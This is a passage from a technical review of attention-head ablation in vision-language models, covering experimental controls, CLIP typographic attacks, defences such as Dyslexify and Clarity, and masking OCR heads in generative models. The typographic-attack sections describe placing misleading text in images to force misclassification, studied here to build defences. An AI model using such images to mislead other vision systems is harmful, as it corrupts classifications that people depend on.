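Ablating heads one at a time to find which ones matter tends to miss abilities that several heads share. When Kim and colleagues ablated single heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. One likely reason is self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the missing one. *Circuit Condensation* reports a similar pattern when a model completes sentences with the right name. Cutting every connection in the circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, but only 15% of those connections mattered when cut individually.

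Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that removing two units together did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each one separately. Adding up single-unit effects is therefore not a reliable way to predict the effect of removing a group.

To test how the number of ablated heads matters, Huangfu and colleagues ablated the top 5, 10 and 20 heads of Qwen3-VL-2B, before any extra OCR training, and compared them with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the damage as the rise in the error score for running text and the fall in the transcription score for tables. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

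| Heads ablated | Text, top heads | Text, random heads | Tables, top heads | Tables, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.194 |
| 20 | 0.397 | 0.007 | 0.280 | 0.255 |

Ablating the top 10 heads does little damage on running text, but ablating the top 20 does enormous damage, so a test that stopped at 10 would have made the top heads look unimportant. The jump could mean that one of the heads ranked 11 to 20 is critical, or that performance holds up until too few reading heads remain. Ablating heads 11 to 20 without the top 10 would help distinguish these explanations. For tables, ablating random heads did more damage than ablating the top heads at 5 and 10, and nearly as much at 20. These figures are noisy because the table test used only 35 examples, but they give little reason to think that the top heads matter more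 than their neighbours for tables in this model.

Kim and colleagues took a different approach to groups. They blocked image information to many random subsets of heads, recorded the logit of the right answer each time, and fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

The vector *x* has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each blocked one, so each coefficient in θ estimates one head's contribution, averaged over many states of the other heads. In all ten VLMs tested, the predicted and actual logits correlated above 0.88. The method needs many runs of the model for every image. It also adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent a pair of heads where either one alone is enough.

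### Choosing and testing on different data

Researchers who choose and test heads on the same images will overestimate how important those heads are. Suppose 336 heads have no effect on reading, and researchers measure each head's effect with a random error of about one percentage point. The head with the largest apparent effect will probably show a drop of nearly three points, even though its expected effect on new images is zero. The bias is greatest when researchers rank heads by how much ablating them hurts performance, but rankings based on attention can also reflect quirks of the particular images.

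Huangfu and colleagues kept 80 examples of each kind of content for the ablation test, separate from the two sets they used to rank heads. They also kept all text from the same source page on one side of the split, because passages from one page share a font, a layout and often vocabulary.

A list of heads can do well on held-out data without being the only list that would. When Makou and colleagues extracted a circuit from Pythia-1.4b three times, using the same kind of inputs, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but each circuit worked almost equally well on the test data for the others. The stability of the list therefore needs a separate check, which the OCR heads passed. Held-out data from the same benchmark also can't show whether heads found on scanned documents matter for street signs.

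### What to compare the damage with

Removing any 20 heads costs a model some of its capacity, so the damage needs a baseline. Li and Subramani build this into their measure of necessity. They ablate a random set of the same size, with the same mix of attention heads and MLPs, and calculate

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{chosen set ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

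A positive value means that the chosen set did more damage than the random one.

Differences in layer can distort the comparison between reading heads and random heads. When Meyes and colleagues removed equal proportions of the filters in each layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, the damage varied greatly from layer to layer. If reading heads cluster in a few important layers and the random heads come from the whole model, removing the reading heads may do more damage only because of the layers they are in. Huangfu and colleagues therefore drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, excluding the top 20 heads. Some of the random heads may still contribute to reading, in which case the comparison understates the role of the top heads.

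The number of random sets also matters. Huangfu and colleagues used five for their main tests. If a chosen set were no different from a random one, it would still do more damage than all five in one test out of six. With 20 random sets, which they used in another experiment, the chance falls to one in 21.

Most heads contribute little to any single task, so beating random heads is a fairly weak test. It shows that the chosen heads are important, but they may be important for everything the model does. A stricter test compares them with heads that are equally important for something else. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, and measured how much more each task suffered from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. With one extraction method, the average necessity was 0.56, so the circuits easily beat random components.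 But performance on a task fell only 0.7 percentage points more when it lost its own circuit than when it lost another task's. This shows that a set of components can pass the random test and fail the stricter one. The result may not carry over to sets of attention heads, though, because MLPs took up a disproportionate share of these circuits (over 90% in the two Gemma models).

Researchers can also test the same ablation on a task that does not need the ability, and a double dissociation extends this to two sets of heads. An unrelated task at least shows whether an ablation has broken the whole model. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the 1% of parameters that mattered most across languages in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from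 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state would fail nearly any test, not only a reading test.

The unrelated task should be about as easy to disrupt as reading. Huangfu and colleagues used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, and accuracy fell by at most 0.56 percentage points. A damaged model has far fewer chances to make an error in a one-word answer than in a page of transcription, so answer length may explain some of the difference between the two tasks' results.

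### The measure

The logit difference compares the score of the right answer with that of a specific wrong one, so it can detect changes too small to alter the answer. In one pair from the character-swapping test by Huangfu and colleagues, the correct digit was 3 and the swapped-in digit was 8. The gap between their logits narrowed from 11.9 to 6.8, but the model still wrote 3, so an accuracy score would have recorded no effect. However, a large change in logits may have no practical consequence, and a long transcription has no single wrong answer to compare with.

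Some studies rescale their measure so that 1 stands for the intact model and 0 for a model with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ the score of the whole model and $m(\emptyset)$ the score with every component ablated. Rescaling makes models easier to compare, but it brings the replacement value back in. Suppose the intact model scores 80 and the circuit alone scores 50. If ablating everything leaves a score of 20, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5. If a gentler replacement leaves 40, it is only 0.25.

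Accuracy is easier to interpret but has a floor. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses scores about 50%, so a fall from 90% to 50% leaves no measurable ability. If removing the chosen heads and removing random heads both reduce accuracy to this floor, the test cannot show a difference between them.

For transcription, a common measure is the normalised edit distance. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's output $\hat{y}$ into the reference *y*, and divides by the length of the longer text:

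$$\text{NED}(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{\text{edits}(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|, 1)}$$

If the sign reads MILL ROAD and the model writes "MALL ROAD", the distance is 1/9, or 0.11. If it writes "The sign says MILL ROAD", the distance is 14/23, or 0.61. The second answer transcribes the sign correctly but scores much worse because the model ignored the instruction to write only the text. Table scores have a similar weakness, since they depend on valid markup as well as cell contents.

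Discarding badly formatted outputs is only a partial solution, because researchers who do so after the ablation may remove the examples on which the model failed most completely. It is safer to select examples on which the intact model follows the format, keep all of them after the ablation, and count format failures separately.

In free transcription, the model continues from its own output, so one misread word can cause more errors in the rest of the line. Feeding the model the correct preceding text at each step isolates the effect of the ablation or masking on each token, but it also helps the language decoder guess the next token from context.

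### A worked example of excess damage

Suppose researchers switch off 20 heads (an invented number) that rank high for reading, then test how well the model counts objects without them. In separate runs, they switch off several sets of 20 random heads from the later layers.

| Task | Intact model | Reading heads off | Random late heads off (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Counting | 70 | 45 | Not measured |

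Ablating the reading heads lowers the reading score by 50 points, and ablating 20 random late heads lowers it by 20 points. The excess damage is 50 − 20 = 30 points, or 0.375 on the scale that Li and Subramani use. Two fifths of the 50-point drop is therefore not specific to the reading heads.

The average of 60 could hide a wide spread. Random sets that scored 66, 63, 60, 57 and 54 would make the result convincing. Sets that scored 80, 78, 70, 44 and 28 have the same average, but the set that scored 28 did more damage than the reading heads did.

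Counting fell by 25 points, half as much as reading, but the table is missing the counting score after ablating random late heads. That score is needed to tell whether the selected heads are fairly specific to reading. If ablating random late heads lowers counting to 50, the excess damage from ablating the selected heads is only 5 points, and they matter much more for reading. If it leaves counting at 68, the excess is 23 points, or 33% of the intact counting score. This is close to the 37.5% for reading, so the selected heads would look like general visual heads.

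The scores expected from guessing also affect the comparison. If every counting question has four possible answers, guessing scores 25, so the intact model was 45 points above chance and lost 25 of them, or 56%. In reading, guessing scores near zero, and the model lost 50 of 80 points, or 63%. As a share of the score above chance, the two losses are almost the same.

If the random sets did not vary too much, the researchers can conclude that these 20 heads contribute more to reading than typical late heads do, for this test and replacement value. The result does not show that the heads are specific to reading, and the remaining score of 30 could come from other heads that support reading or from the decoder guessing.

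### A checklist

- Name the replacement value and the images behind any mean, and repeat the main test with a second value.
- Specify whether the ablation covers the head's whole output, its attention to the image or only certain positions.
- Report the damage for several numbers of heads.
- Choose heads on one set of images and test them on another, with no shared pages.
- Compare with about 20 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer, and show the spread.
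- Run the chosen and random ablations on a second task with a similar form of answer.
- Give the score that guessing would achieve, and count format failures separately from misreadings.

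## Switching off text-reading heads in CLIP image encoders

CLIP cannot write out the words it reads, so most tests of its reading heads measure whether text in an image makes CLIP misclassify the image. If someone sticks a note with the word "pot" on a melon and CLIP classifies the photograph as a pot, the text must have changed the image vector. If switching off a few heads restores the answer "melon", those heads probably carried information about the text.

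### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack is text placed in an image to cause such a mistake. According to the contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), the idea came from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and was the first to notice that it was learning to read. In its summary of that research, OpenAI described "multimodal neurons", single units in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One responded to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering it. Photographs of handwritten text often fooled the model too.

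These neurons suggested that CLIP stores the written and visual forms of a concept together, in which case nobody could remove one without the other. But the researchers found them in a version of CLIP that has attention heads only in its final pooling layer, so the result provides little evidence about heads in a vision transformer. Some concepts also had no neuron of their own. For example, CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons.

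### Separating spelling from seeing

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) found evidence both for and against this entanglement. In one test, CLIP's image encoder alone was used to match photographs of 365 kinds of place with pictures of the places' written names. It matched them correctly 15.6% of the time, compared with about 0.3% by chance, so a playground and the written word "playground" produce related vectors. However, CLIP could also match a picture of a random letter string to the same string typed into the text encoder, picking the right one from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time. Because random strings have no meaning, CLIP must process letters at least partly separately from word meanings.

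They then trained a matrix to project CLIP's final vector of 512 numbers into a smaller space. One version kept the spelling and discarded the objects, and it worked best with 64 dimensions. Another, "forget to spell", did the opposite. With it, they could retrieve a word added to a photograph 0.2% of the time, down from 62.6%. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes attached, it raised accuracy at identifying the object from 49.4% to 77.2%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification from 56.7% to 50.4%.

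Written and visual information therefore occupy largely separate directions in the final vector, but this does not show which parts of the encoder produce them. Gandelsman and colleagues narrowed this down by measuring direct contributions to that vector. When they replaced the direct contributions of every MLP with averages, ImageNet accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points. Replacing those of the attention layers also made little difference until they reached the last four. In ViT-L, these four layers contain the "Letters" head and others whose outputs vary mainly with colour, shape, number or location, though many other heads have no clear role.

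They also showed that switching off heads by role can remove a misleading cue. They tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds, some with the wrong kind of background. In ViT-L, mean-ablating the direct contributions of the location heads raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 47.7% to 72.9%, while ablating the best of five random sets of ten heads raised it to 57.7%. In the larger ViT-H, ablating the location heads raised it only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

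### How Dyslexify chooses heads

Dyslexify, which Hufe and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies the same idea to text. They first added the name of a wrong category to photographs from ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 categories. At each layer, they used one linear classifier to identify the added word and another to identify the object. Accuracy for objects improved gradually, while accuracy for words rose sharply in the second half of the layers and passed 99% at the final layer of every model. Attention layers generally raised both accuracies and MLPs tended to lower them, so the researchers searched the attention heads for the source of the text information.

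The search ranks all heads by the Typographic Attention Score, which is the share of the class token's attention to the image that falls on text. It then works down the list, testing each head with the previously chosen heads already off:

- If removing the head does not improve accuracy on images with added text, skip it.
- If removing it helps but brings the total loss on clean images to one percentage point or more, stop.
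- Otherwise, add the head to the set.
- Stop after ten skips in a row.

In this invented example, the intact model scores 50.0 on images with added text and 80.0 on clean ones.

| Head tested | Score with added text | Score on clean images | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.0 | 79.8 | Add |
| B | 55.5 | 79.7 | Skip |
| C | 60.0 | 79.3 | Add |
| D | 61.0 | 78.9 | Stop |

Removing head D would help, but it brings the loss on clean images to 1.1 points, and the search never tests the heads ranked below it. Skipping head B could also be a mistake. If B and a lower-ranked head carry the same text, removing B alone changes little, and the search does not test B again. The resulting set of heads works as a defence but may be far from a complete list of the heads that carry text.

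The ablation zeroes only the chosen heads' contributions to the class token, so information about the text still spreads between patches, and any other head can still pass it to the class token.

Hufe and colleagues switched off 8 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in the four larger ones, which they report as 4.5 to 10.1% of each model's heads. Their totals for the larger models assume 12 heads per layer, but these models have 16. Either they miscounted the totals or the search left out a quarter of the heads. If the shares are recalculated with 16 heads per layer, the largest is 7.6%, in ViT-L.

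### Gains, costs and surviving ability to read

The table shows the effect of the ablation on ImageNet-100 and on a test of word reading. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Heads off | Objects, with added text | Objects, clean images | Word reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
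| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The ablation clearly weakens the attacks, but the way Hufe and colleagues selected the heads partly guarantees the results on ImageNet-100. They added a head only if switching it off raised accuracy on attacked images, and they stopped before the accuracy loss on clean images reached one point. Images not used in the selection are better evidence. On three sets of photographs with misleading notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points, with no steady trend by model size. On clean photographs of food and aircraft, the losses stayed below one point except in ViT-L, which lost 1.2 and 1.7 points.

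The gains therefore extend to new images. The small losses show that some heads carry text and do little for object recognition, but they do not show that the two abilities use separate heads throughout, because the search tends to leave out heads that serve both.

In the word-reading test, CLIP had to choose the right word from a list for each image in IIIT5K, a set of cropped photographs of words. With a list of 50 words, where guessing scores 2%, ViT-B kept 45% of its original score after the ablation and ViT-H kept 81%. With 1,000 words, ViT-H's score fell from 35.0% to 26.4%. The ablated models can clearly still read, although Hufe and colleagues reasonably warn that they are unsuitable for tasks that need text recognition.

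Classification depends only on which label scores highest, so an attack can fail while the text remains in the image vector. Suppose the image of the melon has a similarity of 0.25 to "melon" and 0.27 to "pot", and the ablation lowers the "pot" similarity to 0.24. CLIP now classifies the image as "melon", although the text signal is nearly as strong as before. In the word-reading test, no melon competes with the text, so the weakened signal may be enough to pick out the right word.

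Methods that improve the attack score by similar amounts can evidently differ in how much reading ability they remove. The forget-to-spell projection gained 28 points on the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected, but it almost eliminated word retrieval. Dyslexify gained between 9 and 31 points on the same photographs and left much of the reading intact. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

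### Shifting a head's attention

Hufe and colleagues also intervened on the chosen heads without deleting their output. They set the attention that the class token pays to itself to a fixed value α and rescaled its attention to the image tokens to fill the rest:

$$a'_{\text{cls}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_j = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}$$

The sum runs over the image tokens. At α = 0, the head draws only on the image, and at α = 1 it draws nothing from it. Raising α weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them. This is stronger evidence than zeroing alone, because general damage to the model would not explain why the text becomes more influential when the heads have more access to the image.

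The heads seem to vary this balance by themselves, attending more to the image when it contains text. Some of the original photographs also drew high attention from the top-ranked head in ViT-B, and these contained watermarks or copyright tags. Total attention to the image was enough to separate photographs with and without added text fairly well, with an AUC of 0.887 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

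### Comparison with other defences

Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains an extra token that goes into the text encoder along with the category names. Hufe and colleagues compared it with Dyslexify in ViT-L on three sets of attacked photographs.

| Method | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | Disentangling (180) | PAINT (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 |
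| Dyslexify | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 |

Dyslexify did better on two of the three sets, but Defense-Prefix gained about three times as much on Disentangling. Defense-Prefix does not change the image encoder, so the image vectors contain as much information about text as before. A gain under attack therefore cannot by itself show that an image encoder has lost any ability to read.

As a second comparison, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. This beat Dyslexify on ImageNet-100 with added text in all five models. If the gain from blurring represents the total harm that the text does, the ablation undid 92% of it in ViT-B, 82 to 88% in ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-bigG, and 67% in ViT-g. These shares are approximate, since the detector can miss text and a blur does not restore the part of the object underneath. They suggest that most, but not all, of the text's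 harmful effect on the class token passes through the chosen heads.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that adjusting the features of a sparse dictionary, instead of switching off whole heads, also gives a strong defence.

### Misleading text on medical images

Hufe and colleagues tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for classifying skin lesions. They selected heads using one collection of images and tested the ablation on that collection and three others. On one melanoma set, adding misleading labels to the images cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the ablation restored it to 81.4%. The ablation hardly changed accuracy on the unaltered images, so the recovery must come from weakening the text's effect.

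The result for HAM10k, a set with seven types of lesion, is much less clear. The attack lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and the ablation raised it by 4.9 points. But the ablation also raised accuracy on the unaltered images by 4.5 points, so nearly all of the apparent protection could be a general improvement unrelated to the added text.

### Choosing heads without labels

Liu and colleagues (November 2026) argue that Dyslexify's ranking is unreliable because a head can attend to text without passing on information about it. They instead rank heads by the Clarity Score or nTAS. Both scores use sparse dictionaries in which each head has its own encoder, and a shared decoder predicts the whole attention layer's output from the features of all its heads.

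Separate encoders ensure that every feature belongs to one head. In an ordinary dictionary trained on all heads together, the head that contributed most to a feature typically accounted for only 10 to 14% of it, compared with 6 to 8% expected by chance. The separate encoders reproduced the layer's output less accurately, but they made the Clarity ranking much more useful. In ViT-B/16, the ranking's correlation with each head's measured effect was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the ordinary dictionary. Separating the encoders did not improve the nTAS ranking.

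Clarity selects heads that score at least one standard deviation below their layer's average. It needs no labels or attacked images, so it avoids the circularity in Dyslexify's search. nTAS needs a small set of images with added text to choose its cut-off. Liu and colleagues then apply the attention shift with α = 1, so the chosen heads pass nothing from the image to the class token. This replaces each head's output with content from the class token rather than zeros, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on zero ablation.

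They tested five CLIP models and averaged the results. The last column of the table shows accuracy on photographs that they edited with an image generator to add neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other realistic text.

| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
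| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| nTAS | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| nTAS, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The largest gain was in ViT-H/14, where the Clarity method raised accuracy on Disentangling from 39.4% to 86.2%. The least certain gain was 6.4 points, for ViT-L/14 on PAINT, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 15.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to Dyslexify because its original results came from a search with more data. Those original results averaged 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT, the best PAINT score of any method here.

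Gating suppresses a head only when it is unusually active. For each chosen head, Liu and colleagues measured the average size of its output to the class token on images without text. At test time, they suppressed the head only if its output exceeded that average by a set number of standard deviations. Gating mainly helps the Clarity method in ViT-bigG/14, where it cut the loss on clean images from 3.3 points to 0.4. It also weakens protection somewhat, most visibly on Disentangling.

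### Random heads and the number of heads

Liu and colleagues also ran a random control, which the Dyslexify experiments lack. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the Clarity set. On images with added text, switching off the Clarity set gave higher accuracy than switching off any of the random sets, in every model. In ViT-H/14, it raised accuracy by 23.3 points, compared with an average of 7.9 for the random sets and 16.5 for the best of them. In ViT-bigG/14, the Clarity set beat the best random set by only 0.2 points, although the random sets lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average. The random sets also lowered accuracy on clean images more than the Clarity set did, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

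The random sets did not have to match the number of heads chosen in each layer, so differences between layers may explain some of the advantage. Even a random set can gain 16 points, perhaps because it happens to include some of the main text heads or because many late heads carry some text information.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used random directions in each head's output instead of a trained dictionary. Their defence worked about as well, so the result does not depend on the dictionary. They also varied the selection threshold in ViT-H/14 and tested the model on RTA-100, which helps show how concentrated the effect is. Text confusion is the share of images for which the model chose the written label.

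| Heads suppressed | Object accuracy | Text confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 66.5 | 27.1 |
| 15 | 76.3 | 15.4 |
| 24 | 75.9 | 14.0 |

Switching off just four heads provides more than half of the total gain, which is strong evidence that the effect is concentrated. But switching off 24 heads instead of 15 adds almost nothing, and the model still predicts the written label in 14% of cases. The text's remaining influence probably comes from heads that rank low on this score or from earlier layers, which the search did not cover.

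Dyslexify's results support the second possibility. Its top-ranked head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12, outside the last fifth of the layers, so the two methods probably switch off partly different sets. In the November comparison, ViT-B/16 nevertheless had similar accuracy under attack on RTA-100 (67.9% with Dyslexify, 66.1% with Clarity and 68.7% with nTAS), so more than one set of heads may work.

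### Text in the image tokens

All of these results concern the class token, but many generative VLMs pass the image tokens to the language decoder. Dyslexify does not change the heads' output to those tokens, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that text can reach other models through them. A decoder attached to one of their "dyslexic" encoders could therefore still receive the words on a sign.

Liu and colleagues tried a broader ablation in the image encoders of three families of generative VLMs. They set the whole output of the selected heads to zero at every position, then asked the models multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 49.9% to 52.3% in Gemma-3-12B, but barely changed in the InternVL3.5 models. The effects were similarly small in the earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, with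 average gains below two points in all seven models tested.

Even these gains may not depend on which heads were ablated. In a separate run on Gemma-3-12B, ablating random heads from the same layers worked as well as ablating the selected heads on the easy and medium questions. The selected heads did better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. The comparison used a single random set of heads. Ablating the selected heads reduced the share of easy questions on which the model gave the misleading label only from 48.4% to 47.4%.

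The difference between the two kinds of token may explain why the ablation has a much smaller effect here. The class token starts out the same for every image, so any information about text has to reach it through attention heads. An image token that covers the letter M contains the shape of that letter from the start. Switching off heads can keep information about the letter out of the class token without removing it from the image token.

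## Masking text-reading heads in models that generate text

In a generative VLM, the decoder's attention heads have to retrieve the words from the image tokens. Three groups of researchers disabled the top-ranked decoder heads to test whether the models could still read text. The models lost between almost none and all of their score, depending on the study.

### Questions about documents with up to 20 heads masked

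Baek and colleagues masked the 5, 10 and 20 heads with the highest OCR scores in two models. Twenty heads are 2.6% of the 784 decoder heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and 2.0% of the 1,024 in InternVL2-8B. They do not specify what replaced the heads' output. For comparison, they masked equal numbers of retrieval heads, which they had ranked on plain text, and of random heads, which they drew five times.

The experiments used four sets of questions. In DocVQA, the model has to copy an answer from an image of a document, and MP-DocVQA spreads the material over several images. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are in plain text, with the passage that holds the answer placed among up to five irrelevant ones. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

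Each cell below gives the score after masking OCR heads, retrieval heads and random heads, in that order.

| Heads masked | DocVQA | MP-DocVQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, none | 76.3 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| 5 | 74.1 / 76.1 / 75.2 | 68.1 / 69.4 / 67.9 | 57.7 / 57.2 / 57.6 | 51.2 / 47.8 / 49.5 |
| 10 | 73.9 / 74.6 / 74.2 | 66.7 / 67.6 / 66.6 | 59.0 / 53.8 / 56.4 | 49.7 / 45.3 / 47.9 |
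| 20 | 59.7 / 67.1 / 75.1 | 47.7 / 62.4 / 67.7 | 56.8 / 36.4 / 57.3 | 47.5 / 37.3 / 48.9 |
| **InternVL2-8B**, none | 39.1 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 36.6 / 39.7 / 39.2 | 32.8 / 35.5 / 35.1 | 60.3 / 56.3 / 55.9 | 33.5 / 32.8 / 34.6 |
| 10 | 30.0 / 39.7 / 38.8 | 25.1 / 35.7 / 34.7 | 59.6 / 55.8 / 57.8 | 33.5 / 28.2 / 29.2 |
| 20 | 24.2 / 38.2 / 38.3 | 20.7 / 36.1 / 34.6 | 56.6 / 58.9 / 57.6 | 34.8 / 25.7 / 33.5 |

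Masking 20 OCR heads left document scores 14 to 20 points lower than masking random heads did. The models with masked OCR heads lost only 1.0 to 2.1 points on plain-text questions, so they could evidently still follow a question and write an answer.

The two models reach that result differently. In InternVL2, masking OCR heads lowers the DocVQA score more than masking random heads does, and the gap grows steadily, from 2.6 points with 5 heads to 8.8 with 10 and 14.1 with 20. In Qwen2-VL, masking 10 OCR heads is no worse than masking 10 random ones, and nearly all of the loss comes when the next 10 are masked. Qwen3-VL-2B behaved much the same way when transcribing running text.

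Some of the smaller differences in the table are hard to trust, because masking 10 random heads lowered InternVL2's HotpotQA score by 6.6 points, while masking 20 lowered it by only 2.3. Baek and colleagues describe the control heads as randomly selected but don't mention matching them to the OCR heads by layer, so part of the OCR heads' effect could come from the layers they are in.

A larger limitation is that both models keep most of their DocVQA score with 20 OCR heads off, 78% for Qwen2-VL and 62% for InternVL2. They may be guessing some of the remaining correct answers, since a question about a date or a total narrows down the possibilities. Running the models without the images would show how much of the score comes from guessing, but Baek and colleagues do not report such a run. The experiment shows that these heads contribute a good deal to reading, but not whether the models need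 them to read.

### Redirecting attention from the sink

Baek and colleagues also tried to make the OCR heads work better. For the four heads with the highest average OCR scores, they took a fraction β = 0.4 of the weight *S* on the attention sink (the first token of the input) and shared it out among the other positions, in proportion to the attention those positions already had:

$$\hat{a}_t = a_t + \beta S \, \frac{a_t}{\sum_{i \neq 0} a_i}$$

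Here $a_t$ is the head's attention weight on position *t*, and position 0 is the sink. If a head had weights of 0.5 on the sink, 0.3 on the letters and 0.2 on the rest of the image, they would change to 0.3, 0.42 and 0.28.

The change raised the DocVQA score from 76.3 to 76.6 in Qwen2-VL and from 39.1 to 40.0 in InternVL2. On MP-DocVQA the gains were 0.6 and 0.8 points. Doing the same to the top four retrieval heads moved the scores by between −0.3 and +0.3. All four results for the OCR heads are in the expected direction but very small. Masking five retrieval heads in InternVL2 raised the same two scores by 0.6 and 0.5 points, and there is no clear reason why that should help a model read. Without a run on random heads, the gains add little to the evidence from masking.

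### Single words with 10% of heads ablated

Feucht and colleagues used a much simpler task, transcribing a single random word on a photograph. They started the answer with "Word:", so that the next token had to be the word itself. The four intact models got 80 to 93% of the words right.

Heads were ranked by how strongly each one's output pointed to the correct word, then ablated cumulatively from the top. Performance had collapsed in every model by the time 10% of the heads were ablated.

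| Model | Decoder heads | Top 10% | Accuracy when intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 448 | 45 | 89% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 1,024 | 102 | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,152 | 115 | 93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 3,360 | 336 | 80% |

Most of the high-scoring heads are in late layers, so Feucht and colleagues compared them with ten random sets of the same number of late-layer heads. Removing the random sets did less damage. This comparison addresses the worry that removing so many late heads would ruin any answer, though a control that also matched the number of heads in each layer would be stricter.

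They replaced each masked head's output with its average over 1,000 images from the same word task, which suits a test of word recognition. But they also averaged over all token positions, so the last position, where the model is about to write the word, receives the same vector as a patch of background. If a head normally behaves very differently at the end of the input, later layers would then receive a vector that rarely occurs there, which could itself harm performance. The random heads were masked in the same way, so comparing against them corrects for part of this error, but perhaps not all of it, because the top-ranked heads may be the ones whose output changes most at the last position.

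The ranking also makes a severe result more likely, because it favours heads that write the finished word just before the model answers. Removing all such heads cuts the last step, however well the earlier layers have recognised the letters. A severe result is therefore good evidence that the word reaches the output through these heads, but weaker evidence that they recognise the letters.

### Transcription in models built for it

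Huangfu and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of the three studies. They used three document-transcription models, GLM-OCR, MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. In each model, they ablated the 20 heads that ranked highest for the type of content being transcribed (running text, tables or formulas). Twenty heads are 7.8% of the 256 in GLM-OCR, 6.0% of the 336 in MinerU2.5 and 6.9% of the 288 in PaddleOCR-VL-1.6.

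They zeroed the heads only while the model wrote its answer, and used separate test pages and five random sets of heads matched by layer. Higher scores are better for tables and formulas but worse for text, where the score is an error rate.

| Content | Model | Intact | Top 20 off | Random 20 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (error) | GLM-OCR | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.086 |
| | MinerU2.5 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
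| | PaddleOCR-VL | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| Tables | GLM-OCR | 0.964 | 0.061 | 0.932 |
| | MinerU2.5 | 0.977 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| | PaddleOCR-VL | 0.978 | 0.111 | 0.950 |
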